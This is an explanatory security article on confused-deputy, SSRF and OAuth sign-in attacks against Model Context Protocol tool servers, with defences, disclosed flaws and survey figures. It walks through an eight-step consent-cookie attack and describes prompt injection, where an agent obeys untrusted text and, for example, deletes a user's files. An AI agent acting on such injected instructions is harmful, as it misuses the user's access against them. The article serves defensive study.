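# Confused-Deputy and Server-Side Request Forgery Risks in Agent Tool Servers, and the Least-Privilege Rules Against Them

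## What is an agent tool server, and how does it become a confused deputy?

An agent tool server is a program that lets an AI agent act outside its language model, such as by reading files, searching databases, sending mail or changing records in an online account. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic gave the protocol to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, by which time developers had published more than 10,000 MCP servers, according to the Japanese trade article *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* in @IT.

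A tool server is a deputy because it acts at the request of others, using its own credentials or a user's. It becomes a confused deputy when a party that lacks a permission induces the server to use that permission on the party's behalf. Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a closely related attack in which an attacker makes a program send a network request to a destination the attacker chooses, often a machine the attacker cannot reach directly. The standard precaution against both is least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its work needs.

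### The parts of the system, and one call followed through

The user works with an AI application, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), this application (the "host") coordinates the language model, keeps the conversation, handles the user's consent and runs one or more clients. Each client connects to exactly one tool server. The model produces text but has no connections of its own. When its text contains a tool call, which gives a tool's name and arguments, the application passes the call to the client connected to that tool's server.

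Some tool servers run locally, as subprocesses that the client starts on the user's own machine. The client and server exchange messages through the subprocess's standard input and output, a transport that Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists as stdio. Remote servers run elsewhere and receive HTTP requests. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, a local server typically has one client, while a remote server has many. A remote server therefore usually holds rights on behalf of many people at once.

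The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol name each revision by the date of its last incompatible change. The five revisions so far are 2024-11-05, 2025-03-26, 2025-06-18, 2025-11-25 and 2026-07-28, and the protocol's site lists the last one as current. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) sets out a plan for two releases a year.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to list the unpaid invoices in an online accounting service, and a remote tool server connects the assistant to that service. The call passes through five steps.

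1. The user types the request into the AI application, under the user's own login to that application.
2. The model reads the request together with a list of available tools and produces a call to an invoice-search tool. It holds no credential.
3. The client sends the call to the tool server and attaches an access token, which lets whoever holds it make certain requests. This token records that the user has allowed this client to use this tool server.
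4. The tool server checks the token and sends a request of its own to the accounting service. For this it uses a different token, which the accounting service's side issued to the tool server.
5. The accounting service checks the second token and returns the invoices. The result travels back to the model, which reads it as more text.

The authority behind the request changes at step 4, as the 2025-11-25 Model Context Protocol specification requires. The server may act as a client of the service behind it, but it must use a separate token and must not pass on the one it received. The accounting service therefore receives a valid request from a recognized program. The request doesn't show whether the user asked for the invoices or a supplier planted the instruction in an invoice the model had just read.

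The tool server has little more information, because the architecture keeps the full conversation with the application and gives a server only the context it needs. That protects the user's privacy, but it also means the server gets each call without the history that would explain it. The current revision goes further by removing protocol-level sessions, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so every request is self-contained.

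With a local server, the chain of authorization has fewer steps and looser controls. The protocol's sign-in rules cover HTTP; a server on stdio should instead take its credentials from its environment, which in practice often means a key the user has pasted into a configuration file. Unless someone has confined it, the process also runs under the user's own account and can open any file the user can. A local server may thus have both a key to a remote account and access to the user's files, even though nobody saw a consent screen.

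### Signing in with OAuth

The tokens in steps 3 and 4 come from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program access to another service without sharing a password. That program is called the client. An authorization server, where the user already has an account, gets the user's consent and issues the access token. In step 3, the client is inside the AI application, and the tool server is the protected service it accesses.

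Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets an access token. The client first sends the tool server a request without a token. The tool server refuses the request and points the client to the authorization server, and it can also state which permissions the request needs. The client then opens the authorization server in the user's browser, using a URL that contains the client's identifier, the permissions it requests, the tool server the token is for, and a redirect address for the browser's return. The user signs in and sees a consent screen that shows who is asking for access and to what. If the user agrees, the authorization server sends the browser to the redirect address with a short-lived authorization code, which the client exchanges for an access token. In this exchange, the client must also reveal a secret that it generated at the start and kept until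 then, so a thief who intercepts only the code cannot redeem it.

Most of the token's protection comes from its scope, a named permission such as `files:read` that limits what the holder may do, and its audience, the service where the holder may use it. An MCP server must reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for that server, and the client must attach the token to every request. Authorization is optional in MCP, so these rules apply only where a developer has chosen to use it.

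Neither property records why a request happened. A token with the scope `files:read` establishes that its holder may read files, but not that the user wanted this file, now, for this task. This hardly matters for most programs, because the programmer decided in advance which requests the program would make. A tool server takes the details of its requests from outside, so it can be made to misuse its permissions, as happened in Hardy's case.

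### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to the file (SYSX)STAT. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write files in the directory where it was stored.

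The same directory held (SYSX)BILL, the billing records. Some user learned the name and supplied it as the debugging file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and debugging text replaced the billing data. Hardy leaves open whether the user meant any harm, but the write would have succeeded either way.

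None of the obvious fixes works. Refusing to write outside the user's directory would block users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Refusing any name in SYSX would block users with legitimate access to files there, and the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code. Refusing only (SYSX)BILL would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever the staff added another. According to Hardy, the output code was correct when written and became wrong, though unchanged, on the day the compiler received its license. To notice the error, the staff would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

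The underlying problem was that the compiler had two authorities and could not tell the operating system which one it was using. It needed its license to write statistics, and it needed the authority of the user who ran it to write debugging output. Tymshare added a system call that let a program explicitly choose between the two. That would have stopped the compiler from overwriting the billing file, but some applications soon needed more than two authorities, file access was not the only kind of permission, and the changes spread through the system. The last time Hardy wrote down the conditions under which a program could open a file, the rule contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

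### The definition in symbols

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, a preprint that argues for its author's own model of authorization, gives the case a compact form. Write a privilege as a pair (o, r), meaning the operation o on the resource r, and let Priv(p) be the set of privileges that a party p holds. A user U and a deputy D produce a confused deputy when four conditions hold for some (o, r):

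1. (o, r) ∉ Priv(U): the user lacks the right.
2. (o, r) ∈ Priv(D): the deputy holds it.
3. U sends a request to D.
4. As a consequence of that request, D executes (o, r).

In the Tymshare case, U is the person at the terminal, D is the compiler, o is "write" and r is the billing file, (SYSX)BILL. The user could not write to that file but the compiler could, so when the user ran the compiler with the file's name, the compiler wrote to it.

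Taken literally, the four conditions also cover harmless cases. The compiler updated (SYSX)STAT every time it ran, though the user had no right to change that file. Gallo handles this by also asking whether the request selected the target and whether the requester was entitled to cause the action, even if only through someone else. The compiler itself selected the statistics file, so that write was its own housekeeping. A payment gateway moves money inside a banking system the customer can't access, but the customer is entitled to cause the payment, so this is ordinary delegation. With the billing file, the user selected the target and had no right to cause the write.

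The refinement matters more for tool servers than it did for compilers, because nearly everything useful a tool server does is delegation. The user in the invoice example may be entitled to see the invoices despite holding no credential for the accounting service's API. A server that refused every action the user had no direct right to perform would refuse most of its work. It must instead check whether each user is entitled to have it perform the action, and a token's scope and audience do not settle that for a particular invoice.

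### Ambient authority and capabilities

The license at Tymshare attached to the compiler as a whole, so it covered any file name in SYSX that the compiler passed to the operating system, wherever the name had come from. Computer scientists call this ambient authority. It applies to whatever a program names, and the request does not show where the right comes from. Tool servers have a great deal of ambient authority. Gallo's equivalents of the file name are the parameters that an outsider may influence in an agent's call, such as a customer number, a document identifier or the target of a request. The server combines that parameter with a credential it already holds, and the credential works for every value the parameter can take.

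Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. The staff would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file when they installed it, and each user who ran the compiler would supply another for the file where the debugging output should go. The compiler would use the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, without handling file names or checking permissions. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for it to give the compiler, so the attack would fail before the compiler started.

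An open file handle in Unix both identifies a file and carries the right to use it, and one program can pass the handle to another that could not have opened the file itself. An OAuth access token can also be used by whoever holds it, but it typically covers a whole class of resources, and the call's arguments name the particular document as text. The name and the right are therefore separate, much as they were at Tymshare.

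Hardy had a professional stake in capabilities as senior architect at Key Logic, the company behind the capability-based operating system KeyKOS. He reports that such systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones built on access lists, in which each resource carries a list of who may use it, but he gives no figures. His warning about mixed systems is more relevant here. Some systems had added capabilities to traditional mechanisms, he wrote, and sometimes suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. A tool server relies on accounts, file systems and web services that use names and permission lists, so adding capabilities to it creates the mixture he warned against. Gallo adds that a capability protects only while it stays with the request that carried it, so a program that stores one and applies it to a later, unrelated request has the same problem as the compiler.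 Researchers have nonetheless built capability systems for agents.

### What removing surplus permissions can and cannot do

The home files license was far too broad because it let the compiler write every file in SYSX when it needed to write only one. If Tymshare had applied least privilege, it would have replaced the license with permission to write only (SYSX)STAT, and the billing data would have survived.

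The user could then have named (SYSX)STAT as the debugging file. The operating system would have allowed this, because the compiler must be able to write there, and debugging text would have replaced the usage statistics. Hardy notes that any solution without capabilities must protect the statistics file too. Least privilege reduces the damage, since losing usage statistics is much less serious than losing the billing records, but it doesn't stop the compiler from misusing its authority on the user's behalf.

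In the notation above, the rights open to misuse are those in Priv(D) but not in Priv(U). Least privilege shrinks Priv(D) to the rights the deputy needs for its work. This removes all the exposed rights only if the deputy needs no right that its user lacks, and such a deputy would seldom be worth running. Suppose an accounting tool server works for forty companies through one service account. If its operator removes the account's right to delete records, no request can delete one through that account. But the server still has to read all forty companies' books. If an employee of one company can get it to accept another company's customer number, the server will return the other company's books, using only permissions it needs for its work.

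Gallo turns this into a small theorem. Three properties cannot hold together in one system:

- The system decides whether to allow an action by looking only at the authority a program holds, and ignores which request led to the action.
- A program may hold authority of its own beside the authority that arrives with a request.
- No request can trigger the use of a right that its sender was not entitled to use.

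The proof is that if the program holds a right that the request lacks, and the check looks only at what the program holds, the check passes. One of the properties must therefore be given up. Gallo considers giving up the second impractical, since real services have legitimate privileges of their own. Gallo would instead give up the first, so that each authorization decision also depends on the chain of events behind the request.

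The theorem is convincing because it follows almost directly from its definitions, but it gives less support to Gallo's own remedy. Gallo leaves open how a system would produce unforgeable evidence of what caused an action, and concedes that a manipulated program could present an action caused by a request as one it started itself. This is a serious problem for an agent whose next step depends on everything the model has read.

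### Four ways to mislead a tool server or an agent

At Tymshare, an outsider could control only the file name given to the compiler. An attacker has more ways to influence a tool server, and can interfere with the sign-in, the token, the network address or the text that the model reads.

A forged sign-in exploits proxy servers that connect many clients to one outside service. The proxy signs in to that service as a single OAuth client, whichever Model Context Protocol (MCP) client it is working for. Because the service cannot tell the MCP clients apart, an attacker who registers a client with the proxy may be able to use the consent a user gave earlier for a different client, and so obtain an access token the user never agreed to. The 2025-11-25 MCP rules therefore require the proxy to get the user's consent for each newly registered client before it forwards the sign-in.

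If a server skips the audience check, which confirms that a token was issued for that server, someone who obtains a token for one service can use it at another. The problem can extend to further services if the server also forwards the token unchanged, a practice called token passthrough. The next service may treat the token as the tool server's own, or as one the tool server has already checked, when it has not.

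Letting an attacker choose the address a server fetches leads to SSRF, where the server's authority comes from its location on the network. Many organisations run administration pages and internal databases that accept any connection from inside the private network, without a token, and none from outside. Let o be "connect" and r be an internal administration page. An attacker on the public internet lacks (o, r), but a server inside the network holds it, so the attacker sends the server an address to fetch and the server connects. All four conditions hold. The authority is also ambient in the strictest sense, since it covers every internal address that anyone can get the server to request. SSRF is not a confused deputy in this sense when the address is public and the server gets the same access as any other visitor, because the attacker could have made that request unaided.

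MCP's own sign-in procedure can expose the authorization server, which controls access to other systems, to this risk. A client may identify itself by giving the server a web address where its description is stored, and the server then fetches that description. The Model Context Protocol specification warns that a malicious client could instead supply the address of a private administration endpoint.

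In a prompt injection, the model follows untrusted text that the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call, as if it were an instruction from its user. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, consider the common definitions of this attack too crude because they count any instruction inside a piece of data as an injection, even though a user may ask an agent to carry out the steps in a document. Under their definition, an indirect injection occurs when the agent follows an instruction from a source without authority and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. A direct injection occurs when an authorized user enters an instruction that conflicts with the task set by higher-ranking instructions, such as those of the application's operator.

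The indirect form fits Hardy's pattern, with the web page's author in the place of the user. That author cannot delete the victim's files, but the agent can, and the page serves as the request. Hardy's compiler received the file name through a known channel, so a careful programmer could at least have marked it as the user's. A language model, however, receives the user's wishes and the page's contents as one body of text. Siu and colleagues write that identifying which passage led to an action requires inferring it from the workings of a neural network. In their example, an agent deletes the file with the number 13. The call is identical whether it is part of a clean-up the user ordered or part of an attack, and the client attaches the same token to it, with the same scope and audience.

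## How can an attacker obtain a user's access through a tool server's sign-in flow?

Forged sign-ins work against proxy servers, which exist because MCP clients and online services handle new programs differently. A program needs a client ID before an authorization server will deal with it, and developers have traditionally obtained one by filling in a form at each service. But an MCP client may have to connect to a server its developer has never heard of, so the protocol adopted dynamic client registration, in which a client sends its name and redirect address to a registration endpoint and receives an ID at once, without anyone reviewing the request. Few online services allow this. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports that 27 of the 660 authorization servers tested did, and attributes the low number to the spam, phishing and denial-of-service attacks that open registration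 invites.

Developers got around the problem by making the tool server an authorization server itself. The operator registers it with the online service once, by hand, and receives one fixed client ID. The tool server then registers MCP clients dynamically, under IDs that it issues. Each connection involves two sign-ins, one inside the other, and each sign-in produces its own code and token. The client sends the user's browser to the tool server, which sends the browser on to the service before completing the client's request.

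### Four conditions and eight steps

The security guide from Model Context Protocol uses the name "confused deputy problem" for one particular attack on these proxies. It requires four conditions at once:

1. The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the third-party service.
2. The proxy lets MCP clients register dynamically, each under its own ID.
3. The service's authorization server sets a cookie in the user's browser after the first consent and doesn't ask again while the cookie is there.
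4. The proxy does not get the user's consent for each client before it sends the browser on to the service.

A fixed client ID, dynamic registration and remembered consent are all normal in working systems. The only fault is the missing consent step at the proxy, which the proxy's developer can add without any change to the service.

Suppose such a proxy connects AI assistants to the accounting service from the invoice example. The attack then takes eight steps.

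1. The user connects an assistant through the proxy and signs in to the accounting service. The user means to give this assistant access to the books, and the proxy has registered the assistant as the client. The service's records show only a user signing in to the proxy.
2. The user agrees on the service's consent screen, and the service sets its cookie. The user believes the consent covers one assistant. The service has recorded it for the proxy's client ID, which every client behind the proxy shares.
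3. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy, gives a redirect address on a machine the attacker controls, and sends the user a link that starts a sign-in for that client. To the proxy this is one more new client. The user sees a link to a tool server they already use.
4. The user clicks. The proxy treats the click as a wish to connect the new client and forwards the browser to the service under the fixed client ID. The browser still has the cookie from step 2. The user does not know that a sign-in has begun.
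5. The service's authorization server finds the cookie and skips the consent screen. According to its records, a user has returned to a program they approved earlier.
6. The service returns the browser to the proxy, which issues an authorization code of its own and sends the browser to the attacker's redirect address with it. The proxy has a registered client, a matching address and a successful sign-in, so nothing looks wrong. The user has seen no question to refuse.
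7. The attacker exchanges the code for an access token. As far as the proxy can tell, a client is redeeming its own code.
8. The attacker calls the proxy's tools with the token, and the proxy fetches the user's books. The service receives valid requests from a program that the user did approve.

PKCE, which requires a client to reveal a secret when it redeems a code, gives no protection here because the attacker's own client started the sign-in and generated the secret. The consent stored for the fixed ID works much like the compiler's license at Tymshare. It belongs to the proxy as a whole, and the proxy applies it to whichever client is named in a link.

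### Consent for each client

The MCP guide requires the proxy to record which client IDs each user has approved and to check that record before forwarding the browser to the service. This breaks the attack at step 4. The attacker's client has a new ID, so the proxy finds no approval and must ask the user for it.

The consent page must name the client, list the permissions it wants at the third-party service and show the redirect address where the result will go, so that the user has enough information to refuse. The redirect address is the most useful of these details, because a client that registers dynamically chooses its own name and can use the name of a well-known assistant. Obsidian Security found proxies whose consent pages omitted such details. The page must also prevent other pages from loading it invisibly, since an attacker could use this to trick the user into clicking "approve".

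FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers, had no consent step of its own until October 2025. Its documentation showed developers how to connect a server to Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service. Entra ID doesn't support dynamic registration, so FastMCP acted as the proxy, and Entra ID asked for consent only the first time a user connected. GitHub's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) describes an attack that matches the eight steps almost exactly. Every developer who followed the documented example would have built a vulnerable server. Version 2.13.0 contains the fix.

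Obsidian Security also examined a server, whose owner it did not name, that had even less protection. The service treated the proxy as a trusted program and never asked for consent, so the attacker did not need a cookie from an earlier sign-in. The proxy also wrote the client's redirect address into the link to the service, where anyone could change it. The attacker could therefore skip registration too, and only had to replace the address and get the user to click the link. A proxy can thus be open to a variant of the classic attack even when two of the four conditions are absent.

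### Consent from the same browser

A consent page alone is not enough protection, because one person can approve the client and a different person can then sign in to the service. Obsidian Security's researchers registered a client, approved it themselves on the proxy's consent page, and copied the address the proxy then sent their browser to. Anyone who opened that address went straight to the service without seeing the proxy's consent page. If the service remembered an earlier consent from that person, the proxy received a valid sign-in and sent the code to the researchers' client.

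The proxy can prevent this attack by adding a state value, which is a random number, to the link when it sends a browser to the service. The service returns the value unchanged. The proxy must also store the value in a cookie or session belonging to the browser in which the user gave consent, and check that the stored and returned values match when the browser comes back. This stops the attack between steps 5 and 6. The victim's browser returns with the attacker's state value but without the matching cookie, so the proxy issues no code. Each value must work only once and expire after a short time, such as ten minutes.

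The proxy must set that cookie only after the user has approved the client, because when the browser comes back, the proxy treats a match as evidence that the person using that browser agreed. If it set the cookie when the browser first opened the sign-in page, a match would show only that the browser had opened the page. An attacker could then use a crafted request to get the browser past the page without anyone pressing "approve", and the proxy would accept the sign-in.

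The payment company Square's MCP server had a consent page but was still open to this attack. The server gave access to merchant profiles, transaction histories and bank account details. Obsidian Security showed with a test client that if a user had connected to the server before, one click on a malicious link gave the attacker every permission the user had granted earlier. Someone else had already reported the problem. Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses for new clients but not existing ones, so an attacker who had registered earlier could continue. Obsidian Security reported its findings to several vendors in July and August 2025, and the vendors had fixed the problems by late September. The maintainers of MCP added explicit guidance on these attacks in the 25 November revision.

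The libraries did not immediately follow that guidance. GitHub's *FastMCP* (2026), an advisory from 31 March 2026, reports that FastMCP had added a consent page but did not check whether the returning browser was the one in which someone had agreed. The finder confirmed the attack with GitHub's own sign-in service and concluded from the source code that any sign-in service that skips repeated consent would expose FastMCP in the same way. OSV's *FastMCP* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, rates the flaw 8.2 out of 10. The developers fixed it in version 3.2.0, about five months after their first fix.

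The same omission can occur in the AI application. LibreChat, an open-source chat program, stored incoming tokens in the account of whoever had started a sign-in, without checking who had finished it. An attacker could start connecting a tool server and send the sign-in link to a victim. Lutra Security's *LibreChat MCP OAuth callback does not validate browser session* (2026) explains that once the victim completed the sign-in, the victim's tokens were stored in the attacker's LibreChat account. This attack did not require a proxy or a newly registered client.

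Checking the browser's cookie works only if an attacker cannot plant one. A subdomain can normally set cookies for the whole domain, so an attacker who controls a neglected subdomain may be able to set one that the proxy will accept. Obsidian Security showed this on the MCP server of the website builder Wix, though its researchers simulated the captured subdomain on their own computer. The MCP guide now requires the names of consent cookies to begin with `__Host-`, which makes browsers refuse a version set by another subdomain.

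### The redirect address

The proxy must also check that the redirect address in each sign-in request exactly matches the one the client registered, without wildcards or partial matches. This prevents an attacker from reusing the user's earlier consent. Without the check, an attacker could send a link that combines the ID of an assistant the user had already approved with the attacker's own redirect address, and receive the code without triggering a new consent page. The check does not stop the eight steps as described, because the attacker registered the malicious address there, so it matches.

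Cloudflare published a sign-in library for MCP servers that lacked this check. According to the advisory reproduced by Fluid Attacks (2025), the library's author knew about the requirement and thought about it at length during the design, but forgot to put it in the code. The advisory calls the omission a basic and well-known mistake.

Some proxies go further and accept only certain redirect addresses at registration, such as those on the user's machine or on domains the operator has approved. This does stop the eight-step attack at step 3, because the attacker can no longer register an address on their own machine. Obsidian Security saw this practice in working servers and recommends it, although the protocol doesn't require it.

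Coroot, a program for monitoring computer systems, had no such restriction. VulnCheck's advisory on Coroot describes a registration endpoint that accepted any well-formed address from anyone. The attack was weaker than the one on Square because the signed-in user still had to approve the client, but approval sent the code to the attacker. In the automation program n8n, even clicking "Deny" sent the user to whatever address the client had registered, according to Corgea's *n8n has Open Redirect in MCP OAuth Consent Flow*. The attacker could use this to send people to a phishing page, but not to get a code or token.

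A recent flaw in Laravel MCP, a package for the PHP framework Laravel, also concerned the redirect address. Under some configurations, an attacker who got a user to follow a crafted link could obtain codes or tokens and take over the user's account. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reports that the maintainers rated the flaw Low because it requires both a click and a particular configuration, and that they fixed it in versions 0.9.6 and 1.0.1. When the article appeared on 30 September, the flaw was not yet listed in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so scanners that rely on CVE might have missed it.

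### Replacing dynamic registration

Under dynamic registration, the authorization server has no independent way to check the name and redirect address a client supplies. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) proposes tying both to a web domain. The client's developer publishes a short file containing the client's ID, name and permitted redirect addresses, and the file's HTTPS address serves as the ID. The authorization server fetches the file when a user signs in. It must confirm that the ID in the file matches the file's address and that the file lists the redirect address in the request.

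An attacker can no longer add a remote redirect address to a known client's entry without controlling that client's domain. The server's operator can also decide which domains to trust, and no longer has to maintain a growing database of registrations. But fetching the file exposes the authorization server to server-side request forgery, as described earlier.

The 2026-07-28 revision deprecated dynamic registration in favour of these metadata documents. Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client that supports every registration method should first use an ID agreed with the server in advance, if it has one. Otherwise, it should use a metadata document if the authorization server accepts them, then fall back to dynamic registration, and ask the user to enter the details only as a last resort.

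Deprecation has not closed the old registration endpoints. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, at least twelve months must pass between deprecation and removal, so dynamic registration will stay in the specification until July 2027 or later. Operators can leave it running after that. Obsidian Security tested 78 MCP authorization servers and found that only 3 accepted metadata documents. According to the MCP guide, the confused deputy attack still applies to proxies that support dynamic registration. New cases have also continued to appear. OSV lists the Coroot flaw as published on 25 August 2026, four weeks after the deprecation.

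Metadata documents would not remove the need for the consent page either. Carleton and Parecki allow for open servers that accept a document from any domain, and an attacker can publish a truthful one on their own domain. If a proxy accepted that document and forwarded the browser without asking the user, the service would still find its cookie and skip the consent screen. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states the consent requirement in terms of dynamically registered clients, which is narrower than the risk. The security guide calls for consent for each client, which is the safer rule to follow.

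### Posing as a known client on the same machine

A desktop program has no web address for a browser to return to, so it usually opens a port on the user's own machine and gives a redirect address at `localhost`, a computer's name for itself. Any other program on that machine can do the same, and the authorization server cannot distinguish between them.

A malicious program can therefore start a sign-in with the ID of a well-known client and listen on the port that client normally uses. The authorization server fetches the genuine client's metadata document and finds the `localhost` address listed in it. The user sees the genuine client's name and approves. The browser then delivers the authorization code to the malicious program, which also holds the PKCE secret because it began the sign-in. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that their method can't prevent this, and that dynamic registration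 has the same weakness.

The current rules require the authorization server to show the hostname of the redirect address and recommend an extra warning when a client uses only `localhost`. Neither helps much, because the genuine client would produce the same hostname and warning. A stronger defence is for the operating system's maker to vouch for the program, as Apple can with DeviceCheck and Google with Play Integrity, but not every platform has such a service. The client's developer could instead run a server that signs a short-lived credential for each genuine copy. Carleton and Parecki note that an impostor might still relay its requests through that server.

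The attack requires a malicious program already running on the user's machine, and such a program may be able to copy the real client's stored tokens anyway. The attack matters most where the operating system stops programs from reading each other's files but lets them all open local ports.

### How common the weaknesses are

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such faults across the public internet. The team searched Shodan and FOFA, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A script sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied as MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random hundred of these by hand and found one false match.

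Of the live servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication, 2,312 (29%) used fixed keys or tokens, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The servers without authentication are probably less of a risk than their number suggests, because most of those the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one exposed a company's internal customer database, where anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records containing names, telephone numbers and addresses.

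The researchers examined 119 servers more closely. They started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration and removed 387 duplicates, 32 that turned out to need no authentication, 573 they could not test, and 7 that completed the sign-in without any user action. They connected to each remaining server through the coding assistant Copilot, recorded the traffic, and reconstructed the sign-in from its first request to the exchange of the code. Some faults were visible in the recorded traffic. To find others, the researchers altered a request, for example by changing the redirect address, and checked whether the server accepted it. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

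The software raised 379 alerts, and manual checks confirmed 325 of them. Every server had at least one flaw.

| Flaw | Servers (of 119) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Registration accepts any redirect address from anyone | 114 | 95.8% |
| Server accepts a sign-in without PKCE, or with its weak form | 81 | 68.1% |
| Consent page does not show the redirect address | 72 | 60.5% |
| Server accepts a redirect address that differs from the registered one | 28 | 23.5% |
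| Server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
| Proxy requires PKCE from clients but omits it towards the service | 12 | 10.1% |
| Proxy accepts an altered redirect address inside the state value | 7 | 5.9% |
| Authorization code works more than once | 6 | 5.0% |
| State value is missing or predictable | 3 | 2.5% |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the stated total, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a difference of ten cases does not change the general pattern.

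The most common flaw, accepting any address from a dynamically registered client, is also the hardest to interpret, because dynamic registration exists to admit unknown clients and the original design allowed roughly this behavior. If the proxy shows a clear consent page and ties the user's answer to the browser, the attacker still has to persuade the user to approve a strange client. The 95.8% figure is therefore the share of servers that leave the first step of an attack open, and it doesn't show that an attacker could take over accounts on nearly all of them with one click. The flaw is still dangerous. Seven of the nine CVE numbers that Zhou and colleagues obtained concern it, including one for a server that gave coding assistants access to error-monitoring data.

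The missing PKCE check matters less for the attacks in this section than its frequency suggests, because an attacker who writes the sign-in link can include their own PKCE challenge and pass the check. PKCE protects a user when an honest client begins the sign-in and someone intercepts the code on its way back. The current MCP rules require clients to use PKCE and to refuse servers that don't advertise it, but an attacker's client will ignore them, so Zhou and colleagues want authorization servers to reject every request without PKCE.

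None of the nine flaws is exactly the consent-cookie attack, so the study doesn't count the proxies that meet all four conditions, but it does show how common the underlying design is. Of the 119 servers, 81 passed users on to another service, and 40 of those wrote their routing information into the state value, as the unnamed server in Obsidian Security's report did. Seven accepted a changed address in that value, including a server for managing databases. On that server, according to the researchers, a victim who clicked a forged link and then completed the authorization at the outside service would have given the attacker control of the account.

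The sample probably leans towards weaker servers. All 119 had dynamic registration because the researchers selected for it, and 316 of the servers they could not test had strict corporate access controls. The search also missed machines behind firewalls. Flaws of this kind are common outside MCP too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. They attribute part of the problem in MCP to how quickly the protocol changed. The first revision, in November 2024, required no authentication, and the rules for remote servers then changed three times in 2025. Many developers also seem to have built only as much of the sign-in as they needed to make it work.

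## Why must a tool server refuse tokens issued for another service?

Whoever presents an access token gets the access it carries, so an attacker can misuse a token even when the sign-in went as the user intended. If an accounting service accepts a token issued for a calendar service, an attacker who has that token can get into the company's books, even though the user agreed only to share a calendar.

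A tool server can accept a token issued for another service, or forward a client's token to the service behind it. The Model Context Protocol security guide calls both mistakes token passthrough, but a server can make either one without the other.

### One token at two services

Suppose a company's calendar and accounting services share one authorization server, and each service has a tool server in front of it. A user connects an assistant to the calendar. The assistant's token records the user who agreed, the client that asked, the scope the user granted, and the calendar tool server as the audience. An attacker who has broken into the calendar tool server copies the token from an incoming request and sends it to the accounting tool server with a call for the unpaid invoices.

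The accounting tool server verifies the signature, which is valid because the same authorization server signs all the company's tokens. The token has not expired, and its scope matches because both services use a scope called `read`. Only an audience check would reject the token, but this server doesn't perform one, so the attacker gets the user's access to the invoices.

To fetch them, the tool server has to call the accounting service. If it uses its own token, the accounting service receives an ordinary request from a known program and logs the tool server's name, as it would for any other call. If the tool server forwards the calendar token instead, the accounting service could still refuse it after its own audience check. Without that check, the service may trust the token because a known tool server sent it. Its log then records the user and the assistant, who are named in the token.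 The log doesn't name the attacker, and at most a network address points to the tool server. An investigator would start with the assistant, which has never contacted the accounting service.

A developer may also deliberately design the tool server to forward tokens. The client gets a token for the accounting service and gives it to the tool server, which relays it unchanged. The token would pass an audience check at the accounting service, so only the tool server could notice that it was meant for another service. But the tool server may be unable to read the token, in which case it can't tell one client from another. According to the Model Context Protocol, a thief with a stolen token can use such a server as a relay to extract data.

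The one merit of deliberately forwarding a token is that the request carries the user's authority, so the tool server doesn't have to add its own. This is close to what Hardy wanted from capabilities. But a forwarded token works for everything in its scope, and every program that handles it can keep a copy and use it until it expires.

### Binding a token to one server

To bind a token to one tool server, the client puts that server's web address in a field called `resource`, which the OAuth standard RFC 8707 defines. It includes the field both in the link it opens in the user's browser and in the later request that exchanges the code for a token. The authorization server records that tool server as the token's audience. When a call arrives with the token, the tool server checks that it is the audience and returns a 401 error if it is not. The calendar token in the example would fail this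 check regardless of its signature and scope.

Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, dates the `resource` requirement to the June 2025 revision, so servers from the protocol's first months may predate it. It is hard to say how many servers skip the check. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls confusion over audiences the most common exploit in production but gives no count. The survey by Zhou and colleagues doesn't help answer this, since none of the nine flaws it covers concerns the audience.

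The address in the field determines how narrowly the token is bound. If two tool servers share a host and the client names only the host, either server could reasonably count as the audience. Under the rules, clients should therefore give the most specific address they can, including the path to the individual server where there is one.

According to Model Context Protocol, the binding also works only where the authorization server supports it, but clients must send the field regardless. OAuth requires authorization servers to ignore fields they don't recognise, so a client that signs in at an older server without that support gets a token and no error, and may have no sign that the token will work elsewhere. Sending the field is still useful because existing clients will get bound tokens as soon as the authorization server adds support.

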